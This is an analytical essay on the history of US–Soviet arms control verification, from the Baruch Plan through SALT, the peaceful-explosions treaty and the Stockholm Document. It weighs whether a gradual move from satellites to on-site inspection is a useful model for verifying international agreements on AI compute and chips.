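# Step-by-step growth of US–Soviet verification as a model for AI agreements

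## What the step-by-step model claims

The step-by-step model of verification is the idea that rival states should start by checking each other's compliance with an agreement in less intrusive ways, such as satellite photographs, and move to more intrusive ones, such as inspectors inside military bases, as confidence grows. The standard example is the United States and the Soviet Union (from 1992 Russia), which between 1972 and 1994 went from watching each other by satellite to exchanging lists of weapons, inspecting each other's missile bases and posting permanent monitors at missile factories.

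Researchers who study possible agreements on advanced AI, chiefly between the United States and China, have drawn advice from this history. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The paper recommends that governments first build a limited system for AI, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly if the political will arrives. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) starts with a narrower step, checking where exported AI chips end up. These checks would help the United States enforce its export controls now and serve as a trial for broader agreements later.

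### Five ways of checking

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is keeping an agreement. Satellites and inspectors collect data, analysts interpret it, and political leaders then decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. No treaty is perfectly verifiable. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of spotting a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. The Reagan administration set a stricter standard, which included detecting violations with no military significance, though the two standards were much alike in testimony to the Senate.

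American and Soviet negotiators ended up with five kinds of verification measure. They differ mostly in intrusiveness, meaning how much access they give to places and information that a state would rather keep closed.

Remote observation, which the treaties call national technical means, uses satellites, radar and listening posts that a state operates from outside the other's territory. States run these systems with or without a treaty, but a treaty adds a promise not to interfere with them or hide things from them. The systems show what is in the open, but can miss what is under a roof or moved between satellite passes. American analysts watching Soviet missile plants from above had trouble telling vehicles that carried treaty-limited missiles from those that did not.

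Declared data are the figures and locations a state gives for its own forces. The other side uses them to know what it should find and where. A declaration can be false or incomplete, and the other side can't detect this from the document alone.

Notifications keep the declaration up to date. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a party had to give at least 24 hours' notice before a mobile missile left its area for another site, and confirm its arrival within 48 hours. In the first eleven months of New START, the successor treaty, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. Notifications don't reveal movements that a party fails to report.

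An on-site inspection shows whether the declaration is accurate at one place on one day, but not what is happening at other bases or at the same base a month later. START let each side choose a missile at short notice, up to ten times a year, and check that it carried no more warheads than the shared database allowed. The host could cover the missile's front end to hide its structure and electronics. The visits confirmed information that satellites and declarations had already supplied, and according to the Congressional Research Service, they were not meant as an independent source.

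Continuous monitoring covers the time between inspections, but only at a single site. The best-known case is the Votkinsk plant in Russia, which had made both the SS-20, banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the slightly larger SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors monitored the plant to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving inside an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). Under START, a fence around such a plant and a single gate with scales gave an accurate count of the missiles coming out. The count did not include missiles built elsewhere or before the monitors arrived.

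### Why inspectors need a list

Suppose a state declares 20 sites and cheats at 2 of them, and its rival inspects 5 at random. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose five sites from twenty, and C(18,5) = 8,568 of those choices miss both cheating sites. The chance of visiting at least one is

1 − C(18,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. Ten visits would raise it to 76%. Reaching a site is not the same as discovering anything there: if inspectors at a cheating site have only an even chance of noticing, the 45% drops to about 24%.

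The real quotas were about this size. New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year, and Russia had perhaps 34 facilities to inspect. If the 18 visits fell at random on different facilities, and 2 of the 34 were cheating, inspectors would have a 79% chance of visiting at least one of the two. This figure somewhat overstates the treaty's effectiveness, because the quota was split between two types of site, and at a missile base the inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile. But inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it, since a government planning to cheat would face a fair chance of exposure every year.

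This arithmetic depends on the state's declaration of 20 sites. Without a declaration, inspectors have no list to choose from and must guess where to go. If the state keeps its forbidden weapons at a twenty-first, undeclared site, inspectors will not find them even by visiting all 20 declared sites.

A list of declared sites indirectly helps expose hidden ones. Once a state has said that all its missiles are at named bases, a single missile photographed anywhere else is grounds for suspicion, and nobody has to count the rest. START's designers relied on this. If a state mixed secret missiles in with declared ones, inspectors might find them at the next inspection. Supporting them somewhere else would cost more and look suspicious if a satellite photographed the site.

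How useful a list of declared facilities is depends on who is looking for undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, designed an earlier inspection system around declared facilities. Baker records that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

### Checking a rival and checking a civilian programme

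The IAEA's job differs from the one American and Soviet inspectors did. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, complains that people borrowing from nuclear history for AI often fail to distinguish the two. The agency's checks, known as safeguards, establish that a country's civilian nuclear programme is in fact civilian. Its inspectors audit nuclear material and try to detect in good time whether enough has been diverted to matter for a weapon. In arms control verification, states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated, using whatever means they have agreed, from resident inspectors to purely remote sensors.

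The politics differ too. A country under safeguards admits inspectors from an international agency but gets no right to send its own to the countries that worry about it. Washington and Moscow each gained access to the other's bases by opening its own. The IAEA's growth, which Baker cites as a weak system becoming strong, is therefore better evidence of what an agency can come to ask of countries that have renounced nuclear weapons than of what two armed rivals will grant each other. Its safeguards began with research reactors and grew to cover every nuclear facility in a state.

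The sites covered by an AI agreement would probably belong mostly to private companies doing civilian work, as nuclear power stations do, but the party demanding reassurance would be a strategic rival, as in US–Soviet arms control.

### What an AI agreement might limit

AI as a whole is a poor subject for a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and regard a complete ban on its military use as unworkable. Narrower rules are easier to imagine, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list several: regular testing of the most capable models for dangerous abilities, safeguards on their release, a halt to work on any model whose risks are unmanageable, public disclosure of models, and limits on military ones. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*,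 works through a specific US–Chinese bargain. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run (the long computation that creates a model from data) above a set size, and allow it to be monitored. This would give each side warning of what the other is building, without setting any cap.

Most such proposals focus on chips and the buildings that house them, because software leaves little for a satellite or an inspector to count. Frontier models, however, require thousands of specialised chips running for months. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activity on that scale, partly because covering anything smaller would mean intruding on smaller computing clusters and even consumer hardware. The supply chain for the chips also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips,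 three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into showing that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing power. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and an intelligence service would find more, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much public information alone can reveal without a declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that close review of known sites cannot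 stop researchers at a small secret data centre from developing new methods and training with them there.

### Order, dependence and trust

People who recommend the step-by-step model usually assert three things at once, and any one of them could be true without the others.

Proponents of the step-by-step model say that verification measures came in a certain order, mild before intrusive. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass set out the post-war treaties by date and observed that the measures had plainly become more varied and intensive. One early exception is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed on-site inspection when neither superpower would open its own territory. They risked little by accepting it, since a continent reserved for peaceful science had no military secrets to expose unless somebody was cheating.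 Even a regular sequence doesn't show why the measures came in that order. Satellites may have come before inspectors simply because engineers could build satellites before politicians would accept inspectors.

They also say that later measures depend on earlier ones to work. The sampling example is the best evidence for this, because inspection without declared data is guesswork. But this dependence does not require governments to introduce the measures gradually. Two governments can agree on declarations, notifications and inspections in one document and start using them within weeks. Under START, inspectors could begin checking the initial declarations 45 days after the treaty took effect.

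The model's case for going slowly is that good experience with one measure built the trust that made the next acceptable. Members of Congress who wanted to keep START's inspections wrote that its transparency "has bred confidence in both Russia and the U.S." Baker suggests a mechanism that depends less on goodwill, in which officials learn from low-stakes use that a method costs less and leaks less information than they feared. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory because nobody trusted the Soviet Union, and that the treaty held anyway. The letter from Congress does not settle the matter, because confidence that grew during inspections cannot explain why the two sides first accepted them.

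### Access that reassures and exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation, not based on trust, of when states accept inspectors. They start from the premise that inspections rarely reveal only whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the gates are, how alert the guards seem and what else is parked there. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it as a bargain between one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it.

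The monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with what it would get under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. S is the total value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and later withdraw. δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. Solving for τ gives a minimum level of monitoring, which rises when cheating would succeed sooner or change the balance of power more.

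There is also a maximum level of access, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by using that knowledge to attack or arm than by keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Inspections are unnecessary if satellites and spies can provide the minimum on their own.

Naval arms control between the world wars fits this well. The great powers agreed, without inspections, to limit large warships, which took years to build in dockyards that spies could watch. They never managed the same for armies or aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could have verified compliance, and Britain refused inspections. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". British stocks had run so low that France, if it saw them, would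 have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

On this account, a state can come to accept inspectors because somebody has redesigned the inspection. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators gave up their demand for access anywhere at any time and proposed a narrower scheme, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Such a redesign does not require an earlier treaty. Earlier experience might still have helped by showing each side what inspectors actually learn, so the trade-off does not disprove the claim about trust, but it does offer a competing explanation for the same events.

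In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the intensity of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. START scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although it covers weapons that are almost as frightening. They attribute the high scores of the US–Soviet treaties to symmetry, since both sides had equal reason and equal ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by specified events to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data. Those measures would be a first step, but would not guarantee further ones.

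Researchers disagree about how severe the trade-off would be for AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the ideal check as one that reveals only whether a state is complying. The paper describes AI in general as too entangled with civilian life for arms control to succeed, but suggests that work on superintelligence might be distinct enough to monitor. Daley is less hopeful because better analytical tools help inspectors catch more violations but also let them infer more about everything else they see. Access that was safe to grant when the parties signed may therefore not stay safe.

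## From refused inspections to satellites and shared data, 1946–1979

The United States first sought intrusive verification. From 1946, it asked for inspectors on Soviet territory as a condition of almost any nuclear agreement, and Soviet governments usually replied that inspection was espionage. The two sides first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after the United States had stopped asking for inspectors.

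### Inspection first

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed creating an International Atomic Development Authority. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the full text of his proposal. The Authority would own or manage every plant that could make bomb material and control the world's uranium and thorium. Its staff could go wherever their work required, and no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system was working.

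International ownership was partly meant to make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run a uranium plant, a plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He wanted the opposite order, starting with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington (Smith, in *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*). Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union abstained when Baruch's proposal came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, in the judgement of OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. Better drafting might not have saved it, since Soviet documents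 in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

The Baruch Plan did include stages. The United Nations resolution that created the commission in January 1946 had called for separate stages, each of which would "develop the necessary confidence of the world before the next stage". But the plan fixed the final outcome in advance, and Moscow would have had to accept foreign managers and inspectors in principle before the first stage began.

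President Eisenhower proposed a less intrusive arrangement, called Open Skies, at the Geneva summit of July 1955. The two countries would give each other maps of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed this as spying too.

He had a point, because the United States would have gained more from reciprocal access. American newspapers and congressional hearings already gave Soviet planners much of what an inspector would have seen. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977), a paper by a Rand Corporation analyst, quotes the journalist John Newhouse on the advantage of "a closed society competing against an open society". But the Soviets did not reject every form of inspection. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, their delegates suggested aerial photography and observation posts along the line between East and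 West in Europe.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958. Explosions in the air could be detected from far away, but distant seismometers often could not distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans and British therefore proposed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

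By the winter of 1962–63 the argument had narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three. American negotiators had once wanted about twenty and came down to seven. They also wanted to settle how an inspection would work, including how large an area the team could search, while the Soviet side wanted to agree on the number first. By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn the offer.

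The gap looks like haggling, but it would have affected the odds. Suppose seismometers left 50 unexplained tremors in a year, 5 of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random. The chance of visiting at least one test is

1 − C(45,3)/C(50,3) ≈ 0.28 with three inspections

1 − C(45,7)/C(50,7) ≈ 0.55 with seven

Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real odds would have been better than this. But a state that tested only once among the 50 tremors would have faced a 6% chance of a visit under the Soviet number and 14% under the American one. Seven inspections could have discouraged a programme of secret testing, but neither number would have been much use against a single test.

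The governments then agreed to a treaty that left out the tests they could not check. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests unless their debris crossed a border. It did not provide for inspections or any other verification. The United States continued its research on detecting underground tests, spending more than $300 million over the following decade. Even so, a White House fact sheet in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976) stated that a complete ban would require some on-site inspection.

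Seventeen years of asking for inspection had therefore produced one treaty, and that treaty had no inspections in it.

### How satellites got round the problem

Meanwhile, the United States was photographing Soviet territory without permission. Its U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August, an American satellite returned its first film from orbit.

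Soviet officials at first objected to reconnaissance satellites, as they had to aircraft. A Soviet lawyer wrote in 1960 that collecting intelligence from orbit was unlawful. Krass gives the fullest account of what followed in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book on verification. American officials advertised the civilian benefits of surveying the earth from space, and began work on a weapon that could destroy satellites, partly to deter attacks on their own. From 1961 they said nothing in public about what they were photographing. In 1963 the Soviet Union stopped objecting, and never officially explained why.

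Krass thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet leaders had realised how useful such satellites would be for watching the United States and other countries. American silence probably helped, since Soviet leaders did not have to justify tolerating a public intrusion. Satellites were also much harder to interfere with than aeroplanes. In July 1963 Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a test ban. This was technically doubtful for underground tests, but it was a major change from the earlier Soviet position that satellites were illegal.

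The trade-off between transparency and security, described earlier, helps explain why the Soviet Union shot down an American aircraft for taking pictures but later tolerated satellites that took equally good ones. By the time it signed any agreement about satellites, the Americans already had years of film, and refusing to sign would not have stopped the next satellite from passing overhead, so formal acceptance did little further harm to Soviet security.

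Ending the deadlock now depended on whether Washington would accept satellites in place of inspections, and the decision took most of a decade. Perry describes a gradual change. By 1965 some American arms control officials had concluded that they could verify limits on missile launchers without on-site inspections. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested in public that the United States could rely on its "own unilateral capability". By the summer of 1968 the government was privately ready to accept a deal on those terms, though it officially kept asking for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union unambiguously ruled them out. The United States was able to drop the demand because satellites had become good enough.

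### What the 1972 agreements required

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, nine years after the test ban. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

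Both contain the same verification clause. It is Article XII of the ABM Treaty, in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, and Article V of the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reprints the other text with an official American commentary. The clause has three parts:

- Each party uses the national technical means at its disposal to check compliance, consistently with international law.
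- Neither party interferes with the other's national technical means when they operate in that way.
- Neither party deliberately conceals things so as to impede this checking. In the Interim Agreement, this does not oblige anyone to change existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

Under the clause, Moscow agreed to protect a practice it had previously only tolerated, though neither side gained new access. The exception for existing practices weakened the promise, since a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. This worried the American delegation enough that it stated on the record that it considered the clause important where submarines were being fitted out or berthed.

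Neither agreement mentions satellites or defines "national technical means". According to Krass, the Americans did not want to list the systems covered, because a complete list would reveal secret systems and an incomplete one might leave some unprotected. American negotiators believed the Soviet side did not want to legitimise American listening posts in third countries. Krass considers the ABM Treaty the first to use the phrase. Perry traces it to the 1963 test ban, but that treaty does not contain it.

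The parties also created a Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential forum where either could ask about something puzzling it had seen. Such questions were necessary because a satellite photograph could show a new hole in the ground without showing its purpose.

An exchange from the ABM talks shows how little the Soviet Union was prepared to declare in 1972. The Americans named their own two test ranges for missile defences, White Sands and Kwajalein, and the Soviet one, near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation did not supply a list of its own and replied that national means were enough to identify the ranges.

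### Limits that a camera could count

The negotiators limited launchers, the silos that hold land-based missiles and the tubes that hold missiles on submarines. A silo takes many months to dig and stays in place, and a submarine can be counted when it leaves the shipyard. Missiles are harder to count because a state can store spares in a shed, and the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone is not visible from orbit. The Interim Agreement limited neither spare missiles nor warheads, although both sides were then learning to put several warheads on one missile.

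The agreement set no number for land-based missiles. It banned new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972, and each side had to determine for itself how many the other had on that date. The official commentary gives 1,054 for the United States and "an estimated 1,618" for the Soviet Union, the latter an American estimate, including those under construction. A protocol did set numbers for submarines. The United States could go from 656 missile tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if they scrapped older launchers in exchange.

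Missiles on trucks or railway wagons didn't fit this approach. The Americans wanted to ban them because limits on them would be hard to verify, but the Soviets refused. On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposal and declared instead that it would regard any deployment of such missiles as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union had not agreed to that declaration and was not bound by it.

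Missile size raised a similar problem. The parties could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States issued its own definition. They did agree not to increase the dimensions of a silo significantly, meaning by more than 10 to 15%. But a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has 1.15³ ≈ 1.52 times its old volume, enough room for a much larger missile. The 1979 treaty ruled this out by capping the increase in volume at 32%, which is what a silo gains by becoming 15% wider and no deeper (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

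Soviet engineers put bigger missiles into modified silos, and American critics called it cheating. When Senator Henry Jackson spoke of a "clear violation", Defense Secretary James Schlesinger conceded that it was a "violation of our interpretation of our unilateral statement", and doubted that this bound the Soviet Union to anything. American surveillance had detected the change, but the two governments had no agreed rule to judge it against.

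### Hotlines and launch notices

The two governments had also been making agreements that did not limit weapons. These confidence-building measures, such as a direct line or advance warning of a missile test, are modest steps meant to lower the risk that one side misreads the other. They would come first in the step-by-step model.

The hotline came first, in June 1963, when the two governments agreed to link Washington and Moscow with a direct teletype circuit. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The hotline gave each leader a way to explain an alarming event before the other reacted, but it did not verify anything.

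The next such agreement, which the State Department publishes as *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, came eight years later. The parties signed it on 30 September 1971, and it took effect the same day. Each must tell the other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. The parties use the hotline for urgent messages.

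Article 4 introduced launch notices, but only for planned missile launches that would go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other. A Soviet test from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka needed no notice because the missile stayed inside the Soviet Union, even though it flew thousands of kilometres. A 1972 agreement on naval incidents extended the notices to some launches at sea.

This chronology only partly supports the idea that mild measures prepare the way for serious ones. The hotline came nine years before the arms treaties, but the 1971 accidents agreement was a by-product of the arms talks. Two special working groups dealt with accidents and communications while the main delegations argued about missiles. The accidents agreement was ready eight months before the treaties because it was easier, and by then the weapons negotiations had been under way for almost two years.

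### Observers at peaceful explosions

The first Soviet agreement to admit American observers came out of the test-ban negotiations and covered underground nuclear explosions for civil projects such as excavation. Soviet engineers were using these explosions. The United States had tried them, found no use that was both feasible and economic, and largely given up.

In July 1974 the two governments signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests larger than 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. They would check this mainly with seismometers outside each other's territory, and to make those readings meaningful they agreed to exchange data about their test sites. Analysts estimate an explosion's yield from the size of the tremor, with a formula of the form

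m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and b is roughly 0.75. The constant a depends on the rock, since hard rock passes on more of the shock than loose, dry rock does. If analysts use a value of a that is 0.3 too low, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of almost 380.

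Each side therefore promised to supply the boundaries and geology of its testing areas, and the coordinates of each test afterwards. It would also give the yield, time and depth of two past explosions in each area, which the other side could use to work out the value of a. A state planning to cheat could understate those two yields to make its later tests look smaller than they were. American officials planned to check the figures against other information. The White House called this the first time either side would give the other data about its nuclear weapons tests. But under the protocol, the main exchange would happen only when the parties ratified the treaty.

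Peaceful nuclear explosions were a loophole, because a device that digs a canal is essentially a bomb. It took another 18 months and six rounds of talks to produce the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two leaders signed on 28 May 1976. It applied the same limit of 150 kilotons to each explosion. But engineers might want to fire several charges within seconds, up to 1,500 kilotons in total, and a distant seismometer would register only the total, not whether one of the charges had exceeded the limit. *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State* (1976) explained that the other party's observers would therefore have a right to be at the site. It called this "a singular breakthrough", because the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation on its own territory under an arms control agreement.

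How much access the observers got depended on the size of the explosion:

| Planned total yield | What the other side received |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Data before and after, no observers |
| 100–150 kilotons | Observers if both parties agreed they were needed |
| Over 150 kilotons | Observers by right, with instruments to measure each charge |
| Over 500 kilotons | Also a local network of seismometers, to detect a hidden extra explosion |

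The host had to announce an explosion above 100 kilotons at least 180 days before placing the charges. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty* on peaceful explosions set out detailed procedures to address the worry that measuring instruments might also be used for spying. Observers who brought their own equipment had to deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose which set they would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days to examine it. The chosen set recorded everything on two recorders, and a random draw decided which one the observers took home. The host's staff took photographs at the observers' request, using the observers' instant cameras, and each side kept a copy.

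This form of inspection was designed to avoid revealing information that the host wanted to protect, and Soviet negotiators agreed to it while refusing inspectors at missile bases. Agreement was easier because the sites would be temporary engineering works outside the weapon test ranges, and because the United States had no plans for such explosions, so observers would in practice travel only one way. Moscow accepted observers because it wanted to keep a programme that the Americans would otherwise have treated as cover for weapons testing. The treaty is hard to fit into a sequence from mild to intrusive verification, since the two governments agreed on observers three years before they agreed on a count of their missiles.

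However, the Senate did not approve either treaty in the 1970s. President Carter pursued a complete test ban instead, and the Reagan administration wanted stronger verification first. According to the State Department's narrative on the *PNE Treaty*, both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, with a rewritten protocol, more than 14 years after the second was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last peaceful explosion in 1988, so no American observer ever used the rights negotiated in 1976.

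### SALT II and the first agreed count

Talks on a longer-lasting replacement for the Interim Agreement began in November 1972 and took six and a half years. Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower limits within that total for missiles carrying several warheads.

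Both sides still checked compliance by national technical means. Article XV in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* repeats the clause of 1972, and the surrounding statements fill in some of its gaps. Neither side could cover its silos if the covers impeded verification. Because satellites could not count warheads, the negotiators wrote counting rules. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile, whatever was inside. Around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where American analysts had trouble telling the silos apart, the treaty counted every launcher in the multiple-warhead total. The Soviet Union also accepted a ban on its SS-16 missile, because it shared so many parts with the shorter-range SS-20 that the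 Americans feared they could not tell the two apart once deployed.

Telemetry, the stream of radio data that a missile transmits during a test flight, caused more trouble. American antennas had been collecting it for years. It helped analysts work out how much weight a missile could carry, which the treaty limited, and how accurate it was, which the treaty did not limit. Soviet engineers began encrypting it in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much the Americans could collect. The compromise allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification. Krass regards this as an attempt to have it both ways. By 1984 President Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of violating the compromise.

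SALT II added declared data to the sequence. In a memorandum signed with the treaty, the two governments agreed on how many weapons each had on 1 November 1978.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

By these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers to reach the lower ceiling, and the United States 34. The 1972 protocol had contained starting figures for submarines, but this was the first agreed count of both countries' entire strategic forces. Seven years earlier, the Soviet delegation had not wanted to name a test range that the Americans had already found.

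The count did very little for verification, though. According to the official American account in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021), the United States did not require the data for verification and did not rely on it. The data was meant to ensure that both sides were applying the rules in the same way. The memorandum gave totals by category without locations, so inspectors could not have used it to choose where to go even if the treaty had allowed inspections.

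Launch notices also became broader. Under Article XVI each side would announce every launch of a land-based intercontinental missile in advance, except for single launches that stayed within its own territory. A single Soviet launch to Kamchatka was still exempt, but two launches timed so that both missiles would be in flight together were not. The parties would update the agreed count at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission. They also signed a statement of principles for the next round of talks, which allowed for "cooperative measures" to supplement satellites but did not mention inspectors.

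SALT II never took legal effect. Carter sent the treaty to the Senate within four days of signing it, but on 3 January 1980, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, he asked senators to postpone their debate, and they never resumed it. Both governments said they would observe the limits as long as the other did, and Reagan kept to a version of that promise while accusing the Soviets of violations. In May 1986 he announced that the SALT limits would no longer determine the size of American forces. A few months later, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to give other countries a right to inspect its military activity.

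## From the first inspections to continuous monitoring, 1986–1994

Between September 1986 and December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors watch its army exercises, count the missiles at its bases and live beside one of its missile factories. Forty years of earlier talks had produced one treaty that allowed observers on Soviet soil, and neither country had ratified it. The speed of this change caught American agencies unprepared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, reports that after decades of Soviet refusals the agencies doubted extensive inspections would ever be possible, and had sponsored little outside research on inspection equipment.

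### Inspectors at army exercises

The first agreement, the Stockholm Document, concerned soldiers and tanks. Thirty-five countries (the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania) began negotiating in Stockholm in January 1984 on ways to reduce the risk of war in Europe. Their mandate set a deadline of 19 September 1986. They ran late, so they agreed to stop the conference clock that evening, and they adopted the document on 22 September.

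An army preparing to invade looks much like an army on exercise. The Stockholm rules required governments to announce their exercises well ahead, so a large force gathering without notice would itself be a warning. The same countries had tried a weaker version in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* gives the terms of both.

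| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an exercise | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | By voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | From the ground or air, with no right of refusal |

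Governments also had to exchange yearly forecasts, and could not hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops without forecasting it two years ahead.

The table is good evidence for the step-by-step model. Over eleven years the notice period doubled, the thresholds fell and a voluntary practice became mandatory. The negotiations were less gradual. NATO proposed on-site inspection in the first week of the conference, and the two alliances then spent eighteen months arguing over whether to agree on concrete measures or only on general declarations. The Soviet Union first showed that it would accept inspectors in the late summer of 1986.

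The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) provided for both observers and inspectors. Each country could send two observers to a large exercise, where the host gave them transport, a briefing and a map but could keep them away from restricted sites. A government that doubted another's account of its activities could send four inspectors without an invitation. The host had to admit them within 36 hours, and they then had 48 hours to look around. No country had to accept more than three such inspections a year.

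American inspectors first used this right on Soviet territory in late August 1987, at an exercise that the Office of Technology Assessment puts at 16,500 troops and 425 tanks. The exercise was 500 troops short of the size at which the Soviet Union had to invite observers, so without the right of inspection no foreigner would have been entitled to watch. The participating countries carried out only five inspections in total that year, according to Harahan (1993), *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

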